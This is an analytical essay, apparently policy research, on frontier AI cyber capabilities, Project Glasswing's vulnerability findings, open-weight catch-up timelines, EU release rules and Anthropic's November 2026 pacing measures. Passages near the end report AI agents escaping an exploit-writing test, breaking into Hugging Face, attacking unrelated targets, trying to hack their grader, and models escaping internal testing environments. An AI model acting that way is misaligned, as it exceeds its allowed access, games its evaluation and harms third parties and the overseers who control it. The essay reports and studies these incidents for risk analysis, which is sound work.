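Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, combined about fifteen hacking tests into a single index in *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026). Most of the tests measure how well a model writes exploits. The best models' scores had risen at a fairly steady rate since early 2025. Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of that trend, with a 90% confidence interval of three to thirteen months, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead.

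*How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, from Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), reports a February estimate that the length of hacking tasks models could reliably complete, measured by the time a human expert would need, was doubling every 4.7 months. At that rate, models could complete tasks about 2.8 times as long after seven months (2^(7/4.7) ≈ 2.8). AISI couldn't measure the jump precisely because Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 solved nearly all of the longest tasks in the test set.

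AISI tested two versions of Mythos Preview, which explains much of the disagreement about how special the model was. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* covers an early version. AISI later tested a stronger one, which Epoch says is the version Project Glasswing's partners received in April.

| Test | Mythos Preview, early version | Mythos Preview, April version | GPT-5.5 |
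|---|---|---|---|
| Expert-level tasks solved | 69–73% | No figure | 71% |
| Simulated company network taken over | 3 of 10 attempts | 6 of 10 | 3 of 10 |
| Simulated industrial network taken over | None | 3 of 10 | None |

GPT-5.5 appeared to match the early version. Digital Watch reports that they scored 71.4% and 68.6% on the expert tasks, a difference The Decoder notes was within the margin of error. The April version was clearly stronger on the longer attacks. Neither simulated network had defenders or any penalty for setting off alarms, so AISI could not say whether the model would succeed against a well-defended target.

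Anthropic had a fairly short lead over GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released to the public with safeguards. On Epoch's index, the lead equaled about four months of ordinary progress.

### Whether smaller models could find the same flaws

Epoch was much less sure that Mythos Preview was better than earlier models at finding flaws. In April, 21 large software makers and open-source projects reported 142% more serious flaws than the 2025 baseline, and in May they reported 262% more. But Anthropic had just promised its partners up to $100 million in free usage, and earlier models might have found many of the same flaws if someone had spent as much on running them.

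The maintainers of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, had already checked their code with several AI tools. Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. The lead maintainer saw no evidence that Mythos Preview did better than the earlier tools. This suggests that those tools were already good, though one well-audited program isn't enough to tell how they compare with Mythos Preview on neglected code.

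The security start-up AISLE claimed that some small open models could recognise several of the flaws Anthropic had showcased. That result depends heavily on what help AISLE gave the models, which Epoch does not report. Anthropic had asked Mythos Preview to search the whole program, but a model given only the few lines that contain a flaw can skip that search. A defender who doesn't know where the flaws are could split a program into small pieces and ask the model about each one. But if the program has 10,000 pieces and the model raises a false alarm on 2% of them, somebody has to check 200 false reports.

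Software built around a model also affects the results. eWeek's *Z.ai’s GLM-5.2 Tests the Limits of Open-Weight Cybersecurity AI* describes a test by the security company Semgrep, in which models looked for flaws that let one user open another's records. The open-weight model GLM-5.2 scored 39%, while two set-ups using Anthropic's coding tool scored 37% and 28%. Semgrep's purpose-built system scored between 53% and 61%.

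It is also hard to tell how much a model contributed to Mozilla's work on Firefox. CryptoSlate's *Firefox finds 20 year old bug and patches 14 months of fixes* reports that Mozilla fixed 423 security bugs in April, about as many as in the previous 14 months. Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (2026) attributes the change to more capable models and to much better techniques for steering them and filtering their output, so Mythos Preview should not be credited with the whole increase.

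The model's main practical advantage over earlier models in finding flaws may be that it wastes less of people's time. Epoch concluded that the model raised fewer false alarms and judged severity better, partly because it could check whether a flaw was real by writing an exploit for it.

### How long before an open model matches it

An open-weight equivalent matters more than a hosted one because attackers can remove its safeguards. In July, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* put the gap in hacking ability between the best open and closed models at four to seven months, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. GLM-5.2, released in June, matched Claude Opus 4.6 (February) on short tasks, but matched only Opus 4.5 (the previous November) on long simulated attacks. CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, separately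 judged GLM-5.2 similar to Opus 4.6.

Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* gives a similar figure for October. By then, the best open model for hacking was GLM-5.3, which scored as well as the best closed models had six to seven months before its release. It came out in August, so it matched closed models from January or February, before Anthropic announced Mythos Preview.

The gap looks smaller on general benchmarks. In May, Epoch AI found that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January.

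Much of the difference probably comes from the subject. *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks*, by Irregular, a company that tests models' hacking abilities, suggests one reason. Open models seem to know enough about security but are less reliable at sustaining a long attack and recovering from setbacks. Epoch's two estimates also cover different models, because GLM-5.3 came out between them.

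*How far behind are open models?*, which covers 17 benchmarks, found that open models lag by four to six months on public tests but eight to ten months on private ones. Developers can tune a model for a public test, deliberately or not, so public benchmarks may understate the gap.

Each estimate implies a different date for an open equivalent of Mythos Preview.

| Assumption | Implied date |
|---|---|
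| Open models lag by four months, as on general benchmarks | August 2026 |
| They lag by six to seven months, counted from April | October or November 2026 |
| They lag the trend by six to seven months, and Mythos Preview was seven months ahead of it | May or June 2027 |

The last row accounts for how far Mythos Preview jumped ahead of the old trend. In April, it was at a level that closed models on that trend would have reached in November, and open models would need another six or seven months to match it. Epoch's full range for the jump is three to thirteen months, so open models could catch up at any point in 2027.

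The August date was clearly too early. In July, UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) tested Kimi K3, the strongest open competitor, made by the Chinese company Moonshot AI. On 41 flaws in Chrome's code engine, Kimi K3 never gained full control of the target, while the best closed models did so in 20 cases on average. It did complete the simulated company network attack once in ten attempts. By that looser standard, open models had caught up less than four months after AISI reported that Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the attack.

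GLM-5.3 came closer in August, but it was still behind on Epoch's index in mid-October. Its reported score on ExploitBench, the test built from those Chrome flaws, was between those of Opus 4.8 and Mythos 5.

These results count against the claim in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* (Uren, 2026) that open models had overtaken the debate by June. Uren was right that the gap had narrowed, but the tests of Kimi K3 a month later found a large difference in the ability that had worried Anthropic most. The date of May or June 2027 could easily be too late, though, because GLM-5.3 scored more than twice as high on ExploitBench as the model its maker had released two months earlier, a much faster improvement than the old trend.

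Attackers may also find a slightly weaker open model more useful than a stronger hosted one. AISI estimated that one long attack simulation cost $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with another open model, DeepSeek V4-Pro, compared with about $85 for Opus 4.5 or 4.6. The open models' safeguards did little to hinder the testers, who tried again a few times when DeepSeek's model refused a task.

### What Glasswing's partners found and fixed

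By 22 May, about six weeks after the launch, Anthropic reported that some 50 partners had found more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity flaws. Cloudflare, which runs a large part of the internet's infrastructure, had found 2,000 bugs in its own systems, 400 of them serious. While testing the model, Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of Firefox, over ten times as many as it had found with Opus 4.6 two versions earlier. A release from the security company Palo Alto Networks contained more than five times as many patches as usual.

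Anthropic has not published how many flaws in the partners' software have been fixed. Cornelißen (2026) points out in *Glasswing* that outsiders can follow only the open-source part of the programme, because companies such as Microsoft and Cisco repair much of their own software quietly. The public figures therefore leave out these repairs, which may be the programme's largest benefit.

For open-source software, Anthropic scans the code, has outside firms check some of the results, and reports flaws to each program's maintainers. *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (Coopersmith, 2026) gives the May figures for disclosures and patches, which Anthropic (2026) updated on 2 November.

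| Open-source flaws | 22 May | 2 November |
|---|---|---|
| Candidates found | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Disclosed to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Projects notified | 281 | 680 |
| Known to have a patch | 97 | 629 |
| Patched, as a share of those disclosed | 6% | 12% |

The number of disclosed flaws without a patch nearly tripled, from 1,499 to 4,458, even though the share with a patch doubled. Anthropic disclosed six to seven flaws for every new patch it learned of. In April it said that more than 99% of the vulnerabilities it had found were unpatched. In November about 98% of all its candidate vulnerabilities still had no known patch, though most of these candidates are unconfirmed.

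Checking vulnerability candidates takes a long time. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Dashboard Lists 37,966 Vulnerability Candidates, 6,009 Confirmed Valid* (2026) reports that outside reviewers had examined 6,376 candidates by 2 November, up from 5,008 on 26 August. They confirmed 94% of these. At that rate, about 20 a day, reviewing the remaining 31,590 would take more than four years, even if Anthropic stopped looking for more.

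In May, Anthropic gave three explanations for the low number of patches: maintainers were still early in the 90 days they normally have before a flaw becomes public, some fixes appear without an announcement, and the people who write patches were already overloaded. Timing no longer explains the low number. Even if all 629 patches were for the 1,596 flaws disclosed by 22 May, 61% of those flaws would still have lacked a known patch more than five months later. Anthropic had sent many of those reports unchecked, at maintainers' request, so some were probably mistaken. If one in ten was mistaken, more than half of the real flaws would still have had no known patch.

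Anthropic also said that serious flaws took two weeks to patch on average. In May, only 75 of the 530 serious flaws Anthropic had reported had been patched. The average presumably leaves out the rest, so it probably understates how long serious flaws go unpatched.

Owners of commercial software seem to have moved much faster. Anthropic reported that business customers used Claude Opus 4.7, a model already on general sale, to patch more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks. They were repairing their own code and didn't have to wait for a volunteer to read a report. For many organisations, having people to make repairs probably mattered more than access to Mythos Preview.

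### Critics of the programme

In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, the security expert Bruce Schneier called the project a fantastic publicity move. He complained that almost none of the flaws had patches and that Anthropic was asking people to trust figures without details. In May the company could fairly reply that publishing details would endanger users, but that defence gets weaker as the disclosure periods end.

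VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) is harsher. VulnCheck, which sells information about software flaws, counted only 217 flaws marked as fixed in Anthropic's detailed public ledger. Just 15 of those had been added since early September, while the number of findings rose by nearly 12,000. The ledger seems to be out of date, since the dashboard showed 629 patches on the same date and VulnCheck had traced 442 published flaws to Anthropic. The higher figure is probably closer to the truth, but it is still far below the number of findings.

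VulnCheck's most worrying figure is the number of duplicates, which rose from 2 in September to 1,670 in November. The firm had warned that the longer a finding waits, the more likely someone else is to find the flaw first. If other researchers can find the same flaws, attackers probably can too. But the "duplicate" label doesn't show who made the other report, and a change in record-keeping may explain part of the sudden rise.

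To deal with the backlog, Anthropic now offers free, regular scans to open-source projects that request them (*Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software*, 2026). VulnCheck objects that this leaves maintainers to check the findings. Of 34 published reports from the service about curl, the maintainers rejected 19 as not being vulnerabilities and confirmed six as minor, while nine still await review. A 94% success rate among flaws that experts have reviewed evidently doesn't hold for the reports every project receives.

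Most defenders were outside the programme. In early June, Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced that about 150 more organisations were joining, for a total of roughly 200. Maintainers of hundreds of open-source projects received reports from the model but could not use it themselves. The public could not use a Mythos-class model to search for flaws until Fable 5.1 was released in September, though weaker models that could do much of this work were available throughout.

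### When a fix shows attackers the flaw

A patch protects people only once they install it, and until then it can help attackers. A skilled person can compare the program before and after the patch, work out what was wrong, and write an exploit for machines that still run the old version. This used to take scarce expertise, but Anthropic reports that Mythos Preview built working exploits by itself from 8 of 18 recent Firefox patches. It also produced 8 exploits from 21 patches to the core of Windows, without having the source code, and these gave an ordinary user full control of the machine.

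Models that anyone can download can now do some of this. In October, Epoch reported that GLM-5.3 had turned Firefox fixes into exploits that worked after a single click by the victim. The developers had published the fixes in Firefox's source code but had not yet sent them to users in an update. The model did this for six releases, for roughly $1,000 each.

Suppose, with invented figures, that users take 30 days on average to install an update, and that the share still exposed after t days is e^(−t/30). If attackers need 20 days to work out an exploit from the update, 51% of users are still exposed when the exploit is ready. If a model does this work in a day, 97% are. A large programme of repairs can therefore make users who are slow to update less safe for a while, even though it improves the software.

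In November, Anthropic's *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) cut the time the company waits before publishing a flaw from 90 days to 30 for serious flaws and 45 for others. A shorter wait makes sense if attackers are likely to find the flaw anyway, and it puts pressure on slow suppliers. But when a volunteer has no time to write a patch, it mainly lets attackers read about the flaw sooner.

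Even the best-resourced partners haven't finished securing their software. In late October, Anthropic's *Discovering and exploiting vulnerabilities in critical, real-world software with Claude* (2026) described five serious attacks that an unreleased model had developed over the previous few months. They included taking control of Chrome after one click and of Linux with no action by the victim. Google and the Linux Foundation had been Glasswing partners since April.

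### Evidence of attacks since April

VulnCheck knew of attackers exploiting only two of the 442 published flaws it had traced to Anthropic, and it takes this as a sign that Anthropic exaggerated the danger. But we would also expect a low number if defenders had found and repaired the flaws before attackers knew about them, which was the purpose of the programme. The count also leaves out any flaws that attackers found with their own models.

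Epoch notes that some sceptics pointed to the absence of a catastrophe after GPT-5.5's launch. That is mild evidence against the most alarming predictions, since AISI had found a universal jailbreak for the model. But OpenAI had safeguards and monitoring, and Epoch was writing only weeks after the launch. Serious attackers may take months to build a new tool into their operations, and they have good reasons not to reveal that they are using it.

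OpenAI's agents, not criminals, broke into Hugging Face after escaping from an exploit-writing test, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. Because the break-in was an accident, it is little evidence of how often criminals use such models. It does show that a leading model can get into the systems of a working technology company, which AISI's tests on undefended networks could not show.

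Counting attacks will probably never give a clear answer. Investigators can often tell which flaw an attacker used, but they can tell much less often whether a person or a model wrote the exploit. A rise in attacks could also come from the larger number of published flaws, slow updating, or criminals' ordinary business decisions.

### What the nine weeks achieved

During the nine weeks Anthropic withheld Mythos-class models from the public, the clearest gains were in software, such as Firefox, whose owners had access to the model and enough staff to act on its findings. Other open-source projects gained much less. About six weeks in, Anthropic knew of only 97 patches, and it learned of most of the other patches after Fable 5 went on sale.

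The June release may not have ended the defenders' head start, because Fable 5's classifiers were meant to keep the public from using it for Mythos-level hacking. If they mostly worked, the head start lasts until an open model catches up, and none had by mid-October on Epoch's index. The head start would then be at least six months, which is consistent with Anthropic's prediction in May that such abilities would become widely available in six to twelve months. The nine weeks before the release mainly gave Anthropic time to build the classifiers.

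The chance of a successful attack (p in H = N × p × D) has probably fallen for well-maintained programs that people update promptly. It may have risen for neglected ones, since attackers now have much cheaper help with published flaws. The number of people with a capable tool (N) has certainly grown since GLM-5.3's weights came out. Releasing Mythos Preview without safeguards would therefore probably add less harm today than in April, but a good part of the reduction comes from attackers already having a tool closer to it.

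Nobody can observe what would have happened if Anthropic had released the model in April. Attackers might have used it within days, or they might have struggled with it for months while thousands of small companies repaired their systems. It is also unclear how much defenders would have done without Glasswing, using the models already on sale. Anthropic says the project prompted many organisations to check their code with ordinary models, so some of its effect may have come from the warning rather than from Mythos Preview.

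Researchers could get better evidence by comparing attacks on programs that Glasswing's partners scanned in April with attacks on similar programs that nobody scanned until later. They could also look for a change in attacks after 28 August, when anyone became able to download GLM-5.3 and remove its safeguards. Both comparisons would require Anthropic's partners to disclose when they fixed their flaws and how quickly customers installed the updates. Most partners have not disclosed this.

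## What follows when the next models are far more capable

Claude Mythos Preview was Anthropic's most capable announced model for only nine weeks. Whether to release it matters less as stronger models arrive, but the reasons for that decision become more important because Anthropic and its rivals can apply them to every later model.

A release rule that works for one model can fail for the next. In the earlier invented example, releasing the first model without safeguards added $18 million in expected harm, and safeguards that stopped 95% of the new users cut this to $0.9 million. Suppose a successor without safeguards would add four times as much, or $72 million. The same safeguards would leave $3.6 million, and they would have to stop 98.75% of the new users to get back to $0.9 million. A developer that releases any model whose safeguards stop 95% of these users therefore accepts four times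 as much expected harm from the second model, and sixteen times as much from a third if the danger grows by the same factor again.

### How fast the models are improving

METR tracks progress with a measure it calls the time horizon. This is the length of task, in the time a skilled person would need, that a model completes half the time. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, estimated in November that the time horizon on METR's mostly software tasks was doubling about every 3.6 months. If that rate held for the eight months after April 2026, the increase would be

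2^(8/3.6) ≈ 4.7

By December, then, the best models could complete tasks more than four times as long as in April. At the slower rate that Britain's AI Security Institute estimated in February for hacking tasks, the tasks would be a little over three times as long.

The time horizon measures the length of tasks a model can complete, not the number of attackers, the strength of defences or the damage an attack could do. Being able to work for longer could make a model far more dangerous if its attacks used to stall halfway, but it might make little difference to someone who has instructions for a weapon but no laboratory.

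The same multiple of task length can also require different gains in ability. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed results for 26 AI systems on 228 tasks and found that moving from 3-minute to 30-minute tasks was much easier for the models than moving from 30-minute to five-hour tasks, although both are tenfold increases.

The growth rate seems more certain than the time horizons. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) allowed for uncertainty about how long people take to do the tasks, and the doubling time always changed by less than 10%. If the November figure is equally stable, the eight-month increase would be about 4.1 to 5.5 times. But a systematic error in the human times could make the horizons too long or too short by a factor of 2.3.

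Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, objects that real work looks nothing like the tests. He compares extrapolations from METR's chart with internal figures from OpenAI and Google. At an 80% success rate, the extrapolated task lengths were 33 times as long as OpenAI's figure and 41 times as long as Google's. OpenAI's figure also grew much more slowly between June and October than the extrapolations predicted. This is a good reason not to expect models to take over messy research jobs as soon as the extrapolations predict. It is less reassuring about hacking, because a model can usually check for itself whether an exploit works, much as it can check its work in METR's tests.

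### Two effects on the older model

More capable successors can make an older model less harmful to release. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), expects AI systems to be "among our best tools" against AI that others build carelessly or use maliciously. If defenders use a better model to find flaws in their software and then install the fixes, an attacker using Mythos Preview will find less to exploit. However, most of the open-source flaws Anthropic has found still have no known patch. Releasing the older model also adds less harm once attackers can get an equally capable tool elsewhere. The older model could therefore become acceptable to release without any change to it or its safeguards.

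Each release can also become the reference point for the next. A developer can describe a new model as a small step beyond what is already public. A series of such steps can add up to a large increase in total harm, as calculated earlier. Anthropic's Fable releases alone could have moved the reference point three times between June and November.

Releasing an older model can be harmless in itself and still weaken the case against releasing a more dangerous successor. To avoid this, a developer could judge the older model against today's attackers and defences, but judge the successor against a baseline from a fixed date. Releasing the older model would then not change the standard for the successor.

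### The European provision on "similarly safe or safer" models

The EU's Code of Practice formalises this kind of comparison. Under the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, a developer that has shown one model to be safe can do less checking on another that is "similarly safe or safer". *The EU Code of Practice*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, gives the example of a company that trains Claude Opus, Sonnet and Haiku together. If the company shows that Opus, the largest, is safe and gives the two smaller models similar protections, it has very little left to do for them.

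The developer first needs a safe reference model. The model must either have been on the market before the Code was published in 2025 or have completed the Code's full risk assessment, with its risks found acceptable and a report sent to the EU's AI Office. The developer must also know enough about the model's design, abilities and safeguards. The Code assumes this knowledge when the model is the developer's own. There must be no other reasonable grounds for thinking the model's risks unacceptable.

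The new model then has to meet three conditions:

- The developer foresees no materially different way for the new model to cause the harm in question.
- The new model scores no higher than the reference model on short tests of general ability and of the dangerous ability, apart from a negligible margin of error. The developer may disregard minor increases that do not materially raise the risk.
- No known difference in abilities, tendencies or safeguards could foreseeably raise the risk materially, and the developer has no other reason to think it has risen.

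The developer must leave a safety margin wide enough to cover errors in these comparisons. The developer also applies the test to each risk separately, so a model could pass on biological weapons risk but fail on hacking risk.

A model that qualifies doesn't need testing by independent evaluators for that risk. The developer also doesn't have to give outside researchers free access to it after launch or publish a summary of its safety report. If the model qualifies for every risk the developer has identified, the six-monthly updates to the AI Office also stop. But the developer must still decide that the model's risks are acceptable, and justify its use of the provision in the report it sends to the office.

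The provision limits drift fairly well for models that are clearly more capable. A successor that scores far above the reference model can't qualify, even if rivals have released many similar models. The provision is much stricter than a rule allowing each release to be 20% more dangerous than the last.

Small steps are harder to rule out, because the Code lets developers disregard minor increases. A developer might try to use each newly qualified model as the reference for the next. The Code seems to prevent this, because a reference model released after 2025 must have completed the full assessment, and the Code describes models that qualify by comparison as having skipped or reduced parts of it. If so, every comparison leads back to a model that the developer assessed in full or that was already on sale in 2025, though the Code does not state this explicitly.

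A stronger model can still become the next reference if its developer puts it through the full assessment and judges the risks acceptable. The Code requires measurable capability tiers and a safety margin, but each developer writes its own criteria for what is acceptable. The provision therefore keeps developers from using a comparison with the reference model to avoid scrutiny of a much stronger one, but it sets no fixed limit on how dangerous models may become.

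It also allows a long time for corrections. If a reference model loses its status, perhaps because people have learned to get past its safeguards, the developer has six months to find another reference or complete the checks it skipped. At METR's rate of one doubling every 3.6 months, the length of tasks the best models can complete would more than triple in that time.

### Anthropic's three measures of November 2026

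On 30 November 2026 Amodei announced several steps that Anthropic was taking because its models were becoming more capable. Three of these steps each delay something different.

| Measure | What has to wait | How long | Stated reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining delay | The first and largest stage of training for the next model | At least six weeks, from November to January | To improve the security of the weights and the model's alignment |
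| Pause in general release | Public launches of new frontier models | Until the misuse classifiers improve | The classifiers were not good enough for more capable models |
| 14-day wait | Use of a new model in research to make future models more capable | 14 days after training, as an experiment | A small first step towards a speed limit on AI that improves itself |

Only the pause in general release withholds finished models from the public. The pretraining delay concerns a model that Anthropic has not yet built. *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) notes that the delay does not affect the models already on sale. The 14-day wait applies inside the company. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that it covers each model that "advances the frontier".

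Some press reports confused these measures. Johnson (2026), in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, first says that Anthropic is pausing the release of its latest model, then gives six weeks as the length of the delay. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, uses "release" for what the article describes as a delay in training. Eadicicco correctly reported a pause in general release. Readers could wrongly conclude that Anthropic will release the withheld models in January, when it actually plans to start training another model then, if it is satisfied with its progress on safety and security.

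Amodei said that neither an incident nor a credible concern about one had led to the pretraining delay. He also disclosed that Anthropic had separately delayed full internal deployment of a frontier model. The company had limited its staff's use of that model while it continued testing and strengthened monitoring and controls.

### When safeguards for weaker models fall short

The pause in general release is strong evidence that safeguards good enough for one model may not be good enough for the next. In June Anthropic called its classifiers robust enough for Fable 5. By November, in a passage Johnson quotes, Amodei wrote that they were "not yet at the standard that we believe more capable models require". Both judgements could be correct, because the second was about more capable models. Anthropic paused even though it had just sold shares to the public, which gave it an obvious reason to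 keep launching products.

A classifier that blocks the same share of requests protects less when each answer that gets through is more useful to an attacker. A stronger model may also need instructions with less detail, which would give the classifier fewer signs of what the user wants. Anthropic also has to train a new probe for each model, so it can't reuse the whole system.

Sending dangerous requests to a weaker model has a similar problem, because the weaker model gets upgraded too. By August, Anthropic had replaced Claude Opus 4.8 with Claude Opus 5 as the fallback for biology. Even if the fallback is always the safer of the two models, the help it gives can keep growing unless Anthropic also holds it to a fixed limit.

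Mowshowitz (2026), a severe critic, grants in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that safeguards solve most of the problems with today's systems in practice, apart from economic and social effects. But he calls the standard Anthropic sets for the industry "woefully inadequate" for a company racing towards superintelligence. His concession is about current models, and the pause suggests that even Anthropic doesn't assume the same will be true of the next ones.

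Of the earlier positions, the fixed threshold gives the clearest answer, which is to keep withholding the model. Anthropic did much the same in November, although its policy left it free to choose. But a threshold set for Mythos Preview does not show how much stronger the safeguards must be for a far more capable model. They must keep the remaining harm within the same limit, as in the 98.75% example. In the passage announcing the pause, Amodei gives neither an end date nor a test that the classifiers must pass.

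### Less time to prepare, and dangers without a patch

Comparison with rival models would at first count against releasing a much stronger model, because no rival offers anything like it. That reason to withhold it ends when a rival catches up. Amodei, quoted in StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026), writes that leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models.

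Faster progress could make this time shorter or longer. A rough formula is

time to catch up = size of the lead ÷ rival's speed

Suppose a new model is ahead by what used to be six months of progress. A rival working at the old speed would need six months to match it, but one working twice as fast would need three. If only the leader has sped up, and its new model is twice as far ahead, a rival at the old speed would need a year. A developer should therefore estimate how fast its rivals are moving now, rather than assume its lead will last as long as the previous one.

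A shorter lead is a serious problem for a developer that is withholding a model while others build defences, because faster AI does little to speed up testing and installing repairs. If the lead falls from six months to three, a defender who needs four months will no longer finish in time.

Software patches can't protect against every danger. Besides cyberattacks and weapons of mass destruction, the Code of Practice requires every signatory to assess large-scale manipulation of people's beliefs or behaviour and loss of control over a model. No update can make millions of people immune to persuasion, and repairing a web browser doesn't make a model obey its developer.

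For these dangers, withholding the model until defences are ready could mean withholding it indefinitely. The developer would have to make the model itself safer, block the dangerous uses reliably, or keep withholding it.

### Risks from a model the public never gets

A model withheld from the public can still be stolen. It may be a more attractive target than a released one, because nobody can get the same abilities by opening an account. The Code requires developers to protect such a model's weights until they publish or securely delete them. At a minimum, the protection should be designed to withstand a group roughly equal to ten experienced professionals with several months and up to €1 million. For a far more capable model, the likely thieves include states with much larger budgets.

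The Code makes an exception for models less capable than one whose weights anyone can download. An older withheld model may therefore eventually need less protection because anyone can download a more capable one, even though that makes the world more dangerous.

The developer's own use of a withheld model is also a risk. Amodei (2026) reports in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that during the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI's agents attacked targets unrelated to their task and tried to hack the program that graded them. The damage was small, but he feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable, equally misaligned group of agents could take over the entire internet with a botnet (a network of hijacked computers) and perhaps cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

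That forecast is the judgement of one executive, whose employer has a stake in the debate. But the danger from internal use is well established. Johnson reports that over the summer, models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and other companies escaped internal testing environments, and that some hacked into real systems. Safeguards aimed at the public would not have prevented this, because no member of the public was involved.

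The Code only partly covers internal use. It bars signatories from developing or using a model whose risks they judge unacceptable, and it counts an AI model that tries to copy its own weights as an insider threat. But it requires the full assessment and the report to the AI Office before a model goes on the market. A developer that keeps a model for its own staff must continue with lighter tests, but may never have to complete the full assessment or the report.

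A withheld model can also help to build its successor. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much this was already happening. METR concluded, according to Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), that capabilities were advancing roughly twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) quotes METR's guess that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. It forecasts that an AI able to replace a company's human researchers will probably arrive in 2027 unless developers deliberately slow down.

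Outsiders can't check much of the evidence for this estimate. METR says that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, to avoid helping other developers, and that much of it had several plausible interpretations. The range of 1.3 to 3 includes both a modest change and a dramatic one.

If the middle of that range is right, a developer can undo the benefit of withholding a model by using it for research. Suppose a company withholds a model for six months but uses it internally, which doubles the pace of work on the next one. The successor then takes six months instead of a year. Defenders get six more months to prepare for the first model but six fewer to prepare for the second, which is more dangerous.

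### How much time the measures would gain

The 14-day wait is the only one of Anthropic's three measures aimed directly at this problem. Amodei proposes a law that would make every frontier company wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a significantly more capable model to improve future ones. He wants to prevent what he calls full recursive self-improvement, in which each model builds its successor without any human involvement.

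The AI Futures Project, which forecasts AI progress, has modelled the likely effect. *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) gives these median estimates for the two waiting periods.

| Waiting period | Delay before AI fully automates AI research | Delay before AI can automate nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
| 14 days | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |
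| 60 to 90 days | About 2 months | About 3.5 to 5 months |

The 14-day figures assume Anthropic keeps the rule throughout the period of rapid progress. The 60-to-90-day figures assume the rule starts in January 2027 and covers every small improvement to a model, which Lifland calls generous. The second milestone moves further than the first, probably because the wait repeats for each new model. Lifland stresses that the estimates are very uncertain.

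The pretraining delay has a much smaller effect in the model. Anthropic will start training at least six weeks late, but Lifland estimates that this would delay dangerous capabilities by only two to three days, or slightly more, since he thinks the model underestimates the delay. Anthropic is continuing its research, so its staff can keep improving methods and existing models in the meantime. A reader of StanislavKrym's post asked whether the company had just finished pretraining one set of models and would have spent those weeks on later stages of training anyway, which can't be determined from the announcement alone.

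Lifland's figure is a good reason to doubt Amodei's description of six weeks as "very substantial" in such a close race. It is a weaker criticism of the delay's stated purpose, improving security and alignment. If Anthropic uses the six weeks to make its model weights much harder to steal before the new ones exist, the delay could be worthwhile even if it slows progress by only two days. Anthropic is also moving more than 100 people, including several senior leaders, from the teams that build its models to safety and security work, which is probably a better sign of its intentions than when a training run begins.

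Amodei and Lifland disagree more deeply about how much time is needed. In September Amodei wrote that an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk, if developers used it well. Lifland thinks making the risk very small would take many years and probably an agreement with China. He would pause AI research as soon as possible to seek that agreement, whereas Amodei considers a pause infeasible and undesirable. But on Lifland's figures, Anthropic's measures would gain far less time than even Amodei wants. The 14-day wait would gain about a month at most, and the industry-wide law Amodei proposes would gain about five months.

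## Whether a developer can be trusted to judge that the risk has fallen

Any rule that allows a release once the risk has fallen needs someone to judge that it has, and so far that has nearly always been the company that profits from the release. OpenAI decided in 2019 that GPT-2 was less dangerous than it had feared, and Anthropic decided in June that Fable 5's safeguards were strong enough. Anthropic will also decide for itself when its classifiers are good enough to end the pause it announced in November.

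Much of the disagreement about thresholds, rivals and defences comes from disagreement about whether developers can be trusted to judge that the risk has fallen. Someone who trusts them can accept a flexible rule, which gives better answers when a trustworthy developer applies it, but someone who doesn't will prefer a cruder rule that a company can't easily bend.

### The developers' case

A developer knows its model better than anyone else. It has the weights, the results of tests that nobody else has run, and records of how people use the model. Britain's AI Security Institute, by contrast, had only a few days with Fable 5 before the launch.

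Developers can also act quickly. After the jailbreak report in June, Anthropic trained a new classifier in under three weeks. In his June 2026 essay *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei asks for more government control but accepts that regulators often lack the information to make good decisions about complicated trade-offs. He adds that Congress can take several years to act.

Companies sometimes accept losses for safety. In August OpenAI reported that securing its research systems had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research". It also paused its largest planned reinforcement learning run, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026).

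A company that causes a disaster can expect lawsuits and lost customers too. How much this restrains it depends on how much of the harm it expects to bear. Suppose releasing the unprotected model in the earlier invented example would earn its developer $5 million and be worth another $3 million to honest users, but add $18 million in expected harm. Society would lose $10 million overall, but the developer would lose money only if it expected to bear more than about 28% of the harm (5/18). If it expected to bear 10%, it would gain $3.2 million.

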